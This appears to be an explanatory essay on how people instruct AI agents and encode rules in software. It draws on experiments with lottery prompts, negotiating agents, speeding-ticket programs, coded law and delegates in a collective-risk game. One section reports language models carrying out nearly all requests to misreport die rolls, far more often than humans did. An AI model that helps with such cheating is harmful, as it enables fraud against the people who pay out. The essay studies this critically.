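To test whether ordinary language can convey an attitude to risk well, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each subject's 13 choices and the instructions the subject had received, and had it write the prompt. An agent using Claude's prompts did significantly better than one using people's prompts, and about as well as one given the choices themselves. So a written description can convey nearly everything the choices do, but most people's descriptions did not.

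Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239. "Highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in the subjects' prompts, while "expected" and "value" appeared seven times as often in Claude's. An instruction such as "take the highest prize unless the chance is too small" can seem complete to its author, who has a feeling for what counts as too small, but an agent has to choose a cutoff. A writer who works through all 13 choices can say roughly what the person's cutoff was.

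Not every AI writes better prompts than people do. When the experimenters repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an agent using its prompts matched 71% of choices, the same as with people's prompts. GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it used prompts written by Claude.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty articulating their preferences. As a second piece of evidence, they report that the two agents performed more alike when a subject's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's. This evidence is weak, since similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Lack of effort could also account for part of the result. Few people would write 1,500 characters to improve their chances of a slightly better bonus, while boredom does not limit Claude's effort. The gap was smaller among subjects who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which fits either explanation.

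Agents can also be given both past choices and a prompt, but the two sometimes conflict. When they pointed to different lotteries, the Claude agent followed the prompt 67% of the time and the GPT-5.4 agent 49%. Two people with the same tastes, history and instructions could therefore get different decisions because they use agents from different companies. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference between the agents, though they did not test this.

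### Preferences that are hard to describe

Past choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of subjects, the prompt did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, because two equally good agents will often differ by a question or two out of 13. But part of it follows a pattern in how people choose that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

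Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. Many people take the $30. Now divide both chances of winning by four, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Many of the same people now go for the $40. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person attaches a value u to each prize and picks the lottery with the highest average value. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the two choices imply:

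u(30) > 0.80 · u(40)

0.25 · u(30) < 0.20 · u(40)

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(30) < 0.80 · u(40), which contradicts the first. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect.

A related reversal, the common consequence effect, starts from the same certain $30, but the alternative is now a lottery with a 75% chance of $30, a 20% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options contain a 75% chance of $30. If that part pays nothing instead, the choice is again between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under the theory, changing a part common to both options should not affect the choice, but it does for many people.

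Ellis and Huang included pairs with these and other probabilities, and counted how many such reversals, out of a possible four, each subject showed in either direction. A quarter of the subjects showed none, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The fitted figures imply that for a person with all four reversals, the agent with the prompt would be about 61% accurate and the agent with the choices about 68%.

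This is probably because such people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory needs to convey only how much they value different sums, while someone who doesn't must also convey how they treat probabilities, especially how much extra they would give up for certainty. "I prefer the safer option" describes the first choice in the example correctly and the second one wrongly. The person's choices reflect their attitudes to both sums and probabilities, without anyone having to separate the two. Careless subjects choosing at random would also produce reversals, but carelessness should make both agents less accurate and does not readily explain why the prompt-based agent lost more accuracy.

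### Choosing the wrong agent

If some people are better at stating and others at showing, each could use whichever method suits them. Ellis and Huang had their subjects choose, with money at stake, which of the two agents would make decisions for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. That comparison included only about 195 people, so it may have missed a modest ability to choose well.

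Most subjects (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they were not choosing carelessly, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the agent given their prompt believed it would do better, when on average it did worse. Those who chose the agent given their past choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference. The mistake did little harm in this experiment because the agents performed so similarly. More seriously, users cannot be relied on to notice when an agent represents them badly, so a company that offers both methods cannot assume its customers will choose the one that suits them better.

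Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace for real goods, raises the same concern. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, at what price, and in what style they wanted to negotiate, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment inside the market that participants did not know about at first. In two of four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. People with the weaker agent got worse deals and did not notice.

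People may also have good reasons to prefer an arrangement that performs worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 243 participants bargained in groups of three with an AI as adviser, coach or delegate. Participants strongly preferred the adviser, yet groups earned the most in total when a delegate was available. Those who kept the final say often altered or ignored the AI's proposals and fell back on more cautious ones. But the higher earnings were a group total, and a person may understand the trade-off and still want the final say over offers made in their name.

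### The same goal in different words

Ellis and Huang's subjects had to work out what they wanted before they could write it down. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) removed that difficulty by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry, one set for a buyer and one for a seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, and neither gained anything. A deal at any price in between divided $4,000 between them. At $19,000, for example, the seller gained $1,000 and the buyer $3,000.

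Participants earned a bonus in proportion to their average gain across the two roles. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting their own instructions. Most people who instruct an agent get no such help. A second set of participants bargained over the same car in person, without agents.

The agents had the same goal, facts and model, but their results depended heavily on who had written the instructions, not just on the randomness in the model's output. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. Participants' measured characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17%, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics.

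eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives fuller figures, but it is a second-hand summary by a company that sells simulated customers and so benefits if people believe that prompts matter. It reports 299 participants with agents and 304 without. The identities of the two people who wrote the prompts explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the $4,000. The variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents than in person, but the standard deviation was only about 8% higher. The typical deal changed more than the spread did, with even splits making up about 35% of the deals people struck themselves and about 14% of those their agents struck.

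This last result resembles the robot and the vase. People bargaining face to face know that an even split is a respectable place to stop, but few would think to write that into their instructions, particularly when their bonus depends on getting more than half.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. It may not be the lasting skill that the name implies. Each participant wrote only one prompt per role, so the effect of an author's skill can't be separated from that of a lucky phrase. A second prompt from the same person, for a different car or task, would help to separate them. The best evidence for a skill is that personal characteristics predicted some of the variation in results, though only a small part. eLLMo attributes everything that those characteristics did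 not explain to machine fluency, but the remainder also includes luck and the model's randomness.

The same study calls the risk that incomplete instructions lead an agent to pursue something other than its user's objective "specification hazard". An employer who suspects an employee of slacking can offer a commission, but a user cannot pay a language model to try harder and has to rely on the wording of the instructions. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible". The agent could plausibly take this to mean getting the highest price, avoiding conflict or closing quickly. The seller learns which reading the agent adopted only after the deal is done.

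Telling a negotiating agent what tone to take can affect the price it gets, even if the user only wants it to be polite. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 120,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm style reached deals more often, but they got a smaller share of the value in the deals they reached. Dominant agents got a larger share.

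Findings differ on how much wording matters compared with the choice of model. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to their results. Anthropic reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. These findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's own researchers wrote the instructions it varied, while the prompts for the car came from hundreds of members of the public and probably differed much more in quality.

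### Instructions that are vague on purpose

All of these people had a reason to be clear, because a misunderstanding cost them money. By contrast, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a task in which a vague instruction could pay better than a clear one.

The 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and had to report each number. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, up to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

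The experimenters randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules, entering the number the program should report for each face of the die. Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program on. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six. A third group of delegators turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

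| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all, gave almost the same rates among those who did.

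Köbis and colleagues explain the decline by the moral discomfort of cheating. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes the dishonesty hard to deny. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to put the lie into words. The program raises individual numbers at random until they add up to the total for that dial setting.

The figure for the dial is hard to interpret because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A person who picked a setting at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. The pattern held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial and when they measured the size of the false reports instead of counting liars. Neither check rules out that some participants chose the middle of the scale because it was unfamiliar. The result for training examples is harder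 to dismiss because a separate group of people, asked what a program trained on each set would do, mostly predicted it correctly. Those who chose a dishonest set therefore probably knew how the program would behave.

Honesty was about 20 points lower among people who wrote explicit rules than among those who reported in person. Vagueness also cannot explain this gap, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating may itself make lying easier, or some participants may have made mistakes when entering their rules.

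These experiments change how an observer should interpret a vague instruction. The subject who wrote an unclear prompt about lotteries failed to convey an intention, and the agent picked lotteries the subject liked less. The participant who set the dial towards profit conveyed the intention well enough for the program to act on it, but left out the part they did not want to say. That participant gained a few cents and could still think of the lie as the machine's. The wording alone often does not distinguish the two cases, so it helps to ask who benefits from the ambiguity and whether the person objects on seeing the result.

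Instructions in ordinary language fall between these cases. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the same die-roll task, about 25% said they had asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Most did not use the vagueness of ordinary language to cheat, but some hinted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent raters judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest. Most of the difference came from instructions that they saw as requests for a little cheating, so either the raters were too suspicious or some participants understated the dishonesty they had asked for.

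People were less likely than language models to carry out dishonest requests. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply. Across the die-roll task and a second task about under-reporting income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The comparison still shows that an employee's conscience can hinder an employer who hints at fraud, and that a machine lacks this check unless someone has built in a substitute.

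The researchers tried to discourage dishonesty by adding a message to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. To write such a ban, a developer has to know in advance what the user will be tempted to lie about.

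## Turning a rule into code

Unlike an instruction to "get the best deal possible", a speed limit seems to leave nothing open to interpretation, because it is a number that a sensor can compare with a car's speed. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether that is true in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013).

### One drive and 52 programs

Four researchers had 52 programmers each write software to detect speeding on a recorded drive and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all used the same data: the speeds a Toyota Prius recorded during an hour-long commute, and a realistic set of speed limits the researchers had compiled by hand. They had two weeks and did not collaborate.

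Only the instructions differed. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave the remaining programmers a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and briefed them in person.

For the same drive, the students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some students, especially those who had followed the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers then asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs enforced the limit. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

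The students had no legal training, and their mistakes cost no driver any money, so their programs may have varied more than those of professional developers would. But a government normally commissions one program rather than 52, so if that program is unusually strict, officials have no others to compare it with.

### How to count an offence

Suppose the speed limit is 55 mph and a sensor takes ten readings of a car's speed, one second apart: 56, 58, 60, 61, 62, 61, 59, 61, 60 and 57. A program could issue ten tickets, one for each reading above the limit, or a single ticket for one unbroken stretch of speeding. If it allowed a tolerance of 10 mph, it would issue none.

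The choice of tolerance also interacts with the method of counting. Let vₜ be the speed at reading t, L the limit and b the tolerance. Then:

tickets per reading = number of t with vₜ > L + b

tickets per stretch = number of t with vₜ > L + b and vₜ₋₁ ≤ L + b

If the car was within the limit just before the first reading, the results are:

| Tolerance | One ticket per reading | One ticket per stretch |
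|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 5 mph | 4 | 2 |
| 10 mph | 0 | 0 |

A tolerance of 5 mph is meant to be lenient, and it cuts the tickets from ten to four if the program issues one per reading. But it doubles them if the program issues one per stretch of speeding, because the car slows to 59 for one second and the program treats what follows as a new offence. A programmer could fix this by requiring a gap of, say, 30 seconds between offences, but the speed limit doesn't specify that number either.

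The number of tickets also depends on how often the sensor takes readings. If the code issues a ticket for every reading above the limit, a sensor that takes five readings a second would produce about five times as many tickets as one that takes one reading a second, for the same driving. An officer with a speed gun rarely has to think about this, because the officer takes a reading or two and then stops the car.

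Even setting the tolerance to zero is a choice. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes how hills pushed the car over the speed limit during the recorded drive, even though its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. A program with no tolerance would therefore ticket a driver who had set the car to obey the law.

### What a specification settles

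The programs varied less in the group that had the written specification, but they still varied. If the specification defines when one offence ends, programmers have no reason to invent their own definitions. They can still make mistakes or differ on questions that the specification does not cover.

However, the text of the speed limit does not contain those answers, so whoever writes the specification has to choose them. If the writer picks a tolerance of 5 mph, every program will apply 5 mph, and the programs' agreement will reflect the writer's opinion. A legislature that wanted 10 mph, or no tolerance, would be no better off, and might be worse off, because 52 programs look more trustworthy when they agree.

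It therefore matters who writes the code. Shay and her colleagues warned governments against outsourcing the coding of laws, because details that seem minor should be decided by someone with the authority to make rules. According to Robohub, they also suggested that a committee set standards for automated enforcement and that the code stay open to inspection.

### People who configure their own rules

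In the speeding experiment, legislators wrote the rule and students coded it. Less should go wrong when the person who decides what a system should do also sets it up.

In *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (2012), Michelle Madejski, Maritza Johnson and Steven Bellovin asked 65 Facebook users who should be able to see information about them on topics such as politics and alcohol. They compared the answers with what each person's settings allowed, and asked the participants to confirm any apparent mismatches. Every participant confirmed at least one. About 94% were showing something they wanted to hide, and about 85% were hiding something they wanted to show.

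The trouble arose partly because people thought about topics, while Facebook organised its settings mainly by type of content, such as photos or posts. No setting let a user hide evidence of drinking from colleagues, so the user had to work out which photos and posts might show it, including ones not yet posted.

These percentages are the share of people with at least one error, not the share of settings that were wrong, so someone with hundreds of posts is included even if only one is misplaced. A majority could not or would not correct the errors, which suggests that some of the intentions were not very strong.

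Professionals make configuration errors as well. A firewall decides which network traffic to let through, using rules that an administrator writes. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool checked the rules of 37 corporate firewalls for twelve well-known mistakes. Nearly 80% of the firewalls had gross mistakes, such as allowing insecure access to the firewall itself. More complex rule sets had more errors. When Wool repeated the study in 2010 with a larger sample that included a second manufacturer's firewalls, he again found poor configurations and the same link with complexity.

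Complexity causes trouble partly because many firewalls read their rules from the top and apply the first that matches. Suppose an administrator writes "allow the sales office to reach every server" and, further down, "block the sales office from the payroll server". Each rule matches what the administrator wanted, but the block never takes effect. Swapping the two rules would fix it. In a list of 100 rules, 4,950 pairs might conflict like this, and someone who checks each rule on its own will find none of the conflicts.

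Wool compared the rules with accepted security practice because he had no record of what each administrator intended. Some administrators may have opened a risky connection deliberately to keep an old system working. His figures therefore show how common dangerous rules were, but they are only indirect evidence of how often administrators failed to get what they wanted.

### Rules for the home

Home automation lets people without any training write rules of the form "if this, then that". These simple rules leave out distinctions that affect what happens. Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak described some of these distinctions in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015).

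A trigger can be an event, such as arriving home, or a state that lasts, such as being at home. Some actions, such as sending an email, end at once, but a light stays on until something turns it off. Someone who writes "if I am at home, turn on the hall light" may expect the light to go off when they leave, but many systems run the rule only on arrival, so the light stays on. Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently and made mistakes when they wrote their own.

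Will Brackenbury and colleagues tested how well people notice faults of this kind in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019). They showed 153 people ready-made rules and asked what the rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, which involved timing, the flow from one rule to another, or mistaken expectations about the system. For most kinds, people predicted a rule's behaviour less accurately when it had the bug.

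The participants were reading other people's rules, and might have understood their own better. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on rereading to catch errors, because the rules people misread were the faulty ones. Interactions between rules are especially easy to miss. One rule might open a window when a room is stuffy and another turn up the heating when the room is cold. Both are sensible, but on a winter evening the heat will escape through the open window.

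### Writing law as code

Legal software has wrongly cut off some people's health care and, in Australia's Robodebt scheme, charged others for debts they did not owe. Many scholars have therefore recommended that programmers stick to clear laws and work with lawyers. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested both recommendations in *Code-ifying the Law*.

Fifteen teams received an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code listing debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The list included debts from fraud, domestic support debts such as alimony, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debt would cause "undue hardship". Each team built a tool that asked users questions and then gave advice. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

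Courts agree that each type of debt needs its own assessment. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each kind of team. Several computer scientists thought the text allowed people to escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan, and they coded it that way even though it seemed odd to them. Other tools stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support, so they never gave advice about the user's student loans.

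The law students generally understood the excerpt, but the code often did not reflect that understanding. Their outlines and flowcharts left out what should happen when a person had two kinds of debt, so their partners guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the program's files fitted together and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code.

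The study had too few teams to show whether adding a lawyer helps a little, since one success in six is practically the same result as one in nine. The teams also had at most five hours and did not have to follow professional standards, so a large company would probably do better. But 15 of the 19 computer scientists, and none of the law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases.

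Even people with legal training can produce different rules from the same law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a project by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders coded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms. The work is also slow. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) use anecdotal reports from large projects to put an experienced coder's output at four or five pages a day, and they test whether language models could help.

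### Laws coded by language models

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models were much more accurate when they translated both tax statutes and individual cases into logic. But two programs that do well on a test can still give different answers for a case the test didn't include.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for those cases directly. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. The researchers matched the conditions in each pair of trees, and a program then searched for every combination of facts x where the two versions gave different answers:

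f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x)

Of the 304 pairs of versions similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Even among the quarter of pairs that shared the most structure, 58% did. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), which compared models' versions with one made by people, also found versions that looked alike but gave different results.

One disagreement concerned a system that police would use to infer people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act bans such systems but makes an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' versions banned the system and four allowed it. They differed on whether the exception covers any police use or only lawfully acquired data. Commentators on the Act also disagree about how to read the exception.

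Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. For example, one model took a rule about who must prove that a contract term was negotiated and turned it into an extra condition for the term to be unfair. The method cannot find a mistake that both versions share, and Vernie and Grabmair found one such mistake in the same provision. The method may also exaggerate how much models would disagree in practice, because each model had only the text of a single article, without the official guidance a lawyer would consult.

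Korean listed companies state each year whether they count as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae's own study measured how often a coded version of the law agreed with 10,901 of these statements, none of which were written by coders.

The law changed in 2015, but a clause at the end of the amendment let firms that had already qualified keep their status until 31 March 2018. A coder who read only the main text would miss it. Including the clause raised agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86% to 89–90%. Dates also matter for American income tax. In one comparison, applying the previous year's law changed the tax due by at least 1% on half of the returns.

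The clause was also unclear about whether firms that were still too big when it expired got a further three years' grace. Bae thought they did not. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the yearly statements, of which 130 fitted Bae's reading and 59 fitted the other. This is useful evidence of how companies understood the law, though a court might decide otherwise.

Bae then gave four language models different selections of the law and had them write the rules. For three of the models, Bae's own way of selecting provisions looked more helpful when scores measured agreement with Bae's reading than when they measured agreement with the companies' statements. This result is exploratory and partly a consequence of how Bae set up the comparison. It is still a reason to be cautious about rising scores, because a model can score well by matching the interpretation of whoever wrote the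 answers.

Better models have probably reduced crude errors, but there is no good evidence that versions now differ less from one another. None of these studies repeats the speeding experiment, and a bankruptcy statute is harder to code than a speed limit. In both the speeding experiment and the Australian copyright project, the coders' versions became more similar once someone had settled the disputed points in advance, which a more capable programmer cannot do just by reading the text more carefully.

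### Ambiguities that were already in the rule

Defenders of automation can reply that programmers did not create most of these disagreements. The speed limit did not specify how to count an offence, and nobody noticed because police officers used their judgement. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". If legislators chose a limit of 55 expecting officers to ignore 58, the text of the law already differed from their intention before anyone wrote a program that tickets drivers at 56.

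The split over the AI Act supports this reply, since people had the same disagreement without programming anything. Bae mentions another example from Italy, where competing readings of the electoral law give parliamentary seats to different candidates based on the same 2022 votes. Writing each reading as exact steps shows who would gain or lose a seat.

In the bankruptcy study, courts agreed that each debt should be treated separately, so the 13 tools that failed to do so were wrong. Courts disagree about "undue hardship", however, and most of the teams without a law student left that ambiguity unresolved by asking users whether they would suffer undue hardship.

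The law students recognised the phrase as ambiguous, and most tried to make it exact enough for a computer. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. Another team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing for small comforts such as a television or a pet. These tools resolved the ambiguity against the debtor, although a coder could instead err on the generous side. Six teams and one statute are too few to show that code generally makes rules harsher.

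The choices made in code are also visible only to people who look for them. At the conference where Shay and her colleagues' paper appeared, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that tax preparation software contains many legal judgements, which the American tax authority accepts largely without question. A taxpayer who sees only the final figure cannot tell that another reasonable program would have produced a different one.

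Discretion can be inconsistent, since an officer who forgives one driver at 60 mph may ticket the next. A program applies the same tolerance to both, and if the code is public, drivers can dispute how large it is. Hartzog and colleagues propose adding human judgement at one stage of enforcement whenever a machine takes over another. Officials can also program some leniency into the machine. Many red-light cameras, for example, ignore cars that enter a junction within a tenth or two of a second after the light turns red.

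## Programming a delegate to deal with other people

A red-light camera issues a ticket regardless of what other drivers do, but many delegates have to act among people or programs that make their own decisions. Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of an apartment building with a shared battery, where each tenant's agent has to meet that tenant's needs without draining the battery. An agent that charges a car every evening may work well until the neighbours buy electric cars too.

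Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, distinguishes an action from a strategy. An action is a single choice, such as paying 2 units into a fund today. A strategy specifies an action for every way that events could have gone so far. People who choose for themselves only have to decide what to do in the situations that arise, while people who program a delegate have to decide in advance for every situation that could arise. They also cannot judge a strategy on its own, because its result depends on the strategies that other participants use.

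### The collective-risk game

The experiments on programmed delegates that began this line of research in Brussels use the collective-risk dilemma. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008 to imitate the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. In the version that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose what they have left.

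A player who pays a fair share of 2 units a round has 20 left at the end. A player who pays nothing can keep all 40 if the others make up the difference. But if nobody pays, each player has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 units on average.

A complete strategy for this game would be enormous. Six players with three options each can produce 729 (3⁶) different first rounds, and a full strategy would need an answer to each one. Before the last round there are 3⁵⁴ possible histories, or about 5.8 × 10²⁵. The experimenters therefore reduced a delegate to five numbers. The first is its payment in round one, and the second is a threshold τ between 0 and 20. The other three determine what it pays in each later round t, depending on S, the total that the other five players paid in the round before:

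payment in round t = *low* if Sₜ₋₁ < τ, *equal* if Sₜ₋₁ = τ, *high* if Sₜ₋₁ > τ

Each payment can be 0, 2 or 4. These five numbers still allow more than 800 different delegates.

### A group that stops at 110

Suppose a player wants a fair delegate that helps out when the others fall behind. The player sets the first payment to 2 and the threshold to 10, which is what the other five players pay in a round if each gives a fair share. After the first round, the delegate pays 4 if the others paid less than 10 in the previous round, 2 if they paid exactly 10, and 0 if they paid more. If all six players program this delegate, each delegate pays 2 in every round and the pot reaches exactly 120.

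If a delegate that never pays replaces one of the six, the other five pay 2 each in the first round. For each of them, the others' total is 8, which is below 10, so all five pay 4 in the second round. The others' total is then 16, so all five pay nothing in the third.

| Round | Each of the five pays | Group pays | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
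| 4 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 70 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 110 |

The group misses the target by 10 units. The five players with fair delegates each have 18 units left and a 90% chance of losing them, which is worth 1.8 units on average instead of 20. The sixth player also does badly, because a 10% chance of keeping 40 units is worth 4 on average, while a sixth copy of the fair delegate would have brought 20.

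The fair delegates fail because all five correct the same shortfall at once. The group is 2 units short in the first round, and they respond by together paying 10 more than before. A person would probably notice the problem in time. After eight rounds the pot holds 90, and five people could still reach the target by paying 2 each in the ninth round and 4 each in the tenth. But the delegates pay nothing in the ninth round, so the group needs 30 units in the tenth, when six players can pay at most 24.

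Changing one number prevents this failure. If the five delegates pay 2 instead of 0 when the others have paid more than 10, the group pays 10 and 20 in alternate rounds and reaches 120 in the eighth round. If the delegates then stop paying, each of the five players keeps 16 units, and the player whose delegate never paid keeps 40. The same never-paying delegate therefore earns its player an average of 4 units in one group and 40 in the other.

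If the original five delegates start more generously, with 4 instead of 2, the group does worse, paying 20 and 0 in alternate rounds and ending at 100. But a group of six copies of any one of these three fair delegates reaches exactly 120. A designer who tested a delegate only against copies of itself would have no reason to prefer one version to another.

### Groups of delegates and groups of people

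Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the game in a laboratory, mostly with university students. Some players picked one of five ready-made delegates. Three of these paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units. The fourth paid only if the others had paid 10 or less, to compensate for them, and the fifth paid only if they had paid 10 or more, to reciprocate. The experimenters labelled the delegates with letters so that the names would not suggest which was fairest. Other players set the five numbers themselves. Nobody could change a delegate once the game began. For comparison, the researchers used groups from an earlier experiment in which people had made their own payments.

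| Who made the payments | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Six ready-made delegates | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six customised delegates | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three customised delegates | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

The published article reports the same success rates as the preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021). The samples are small, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented further sessions. One more failure among the groups with customised delegates would have cut their success rate to 75%. Across both kinds of delegate, 20 of 23 groups succeeded. If delegation had no effect, a difference at least this large between these groups and the human groups would still occur by chance about one time in five.

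The players' choices are better evidence than the success rates, because there were 138 of them. Fewer players picked the delegate that never paid than a model based on in-person play predicted, and more picked the one that always paid 4. Among the 48 customised delegates, about 31% always paid 2, and about 41% paid more when the others paid less, like the fair delegate in the example. Only 8% never paid. According to the preprint, most players said in a survey afterwards that they had wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own gain.

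Most players would still prefer to play for themselves if they took part again, although those who had customised a delegate were more often willing to delegate again. Players had tried only one version of the game, so they could not tell that groups with delegates had done better. Delegation also spread the winnings less evenly, and some players may have disliked watching their delegate pay for someone else's winnings.

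### Accurate but imprecise

The later experiment by Terrucha and colleagues used many more groups and had a less encouraging result. They recruited 460 people online, in groups of four with a target of 80. In some groups, players could pay 0, 2 or 4 each round, and in others they could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. In each condition, some groups delegated and some did not. After the first game, the experimenters announced an unexpected second game with the same groups, and players with delegates could reprogram them.

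The researchers also reduced the risk of losing everything from 90% to 50%. If everyone in a group pays a fair share, each player still keeps 20 coins. If nobody pays, each player now has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group that misses the target may therefore have chosen to gamble, which makes it harder to tell from the result alone whether anything went wrong.

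| | Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Terrucha and colleagues, first game |
|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 6 | 4 |
| Target | 120 | 80 |
| Risk of loss if the group misses it | 90% | 50% |
| Success without delegates | 8 of 12 (67%) | 37 of 44 (84%) |
| Success with delegates | 20 of 23 (87%) | 42 of 71 (59%) |

This time, groups did worse with delegates. Almost all of the difference came from the groups with five possible payments, where 91% succeeded without delegates and about half with them. Groups with three possible payments showed no significant difference. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups, lower risk and finer choice of payments may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. The earlier comparison was also too small to rule out chance.

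The delegates made payments more often than people who played in person, and with three possible payments their groups paid significantly more in total, so their owners' stinginess does not explain why they failed. In those groups the average pot was about 92 coins in the first game and 79.85 in the second, almost exactly the target of 80. But individual groups varied widely around these averages, which is why Terrucha and colleagues call the delegates accurate but imprecise. Two groups that collect 70 and 90 coins, for example, average 80, but one misses the target and the other wastes 10 coins.

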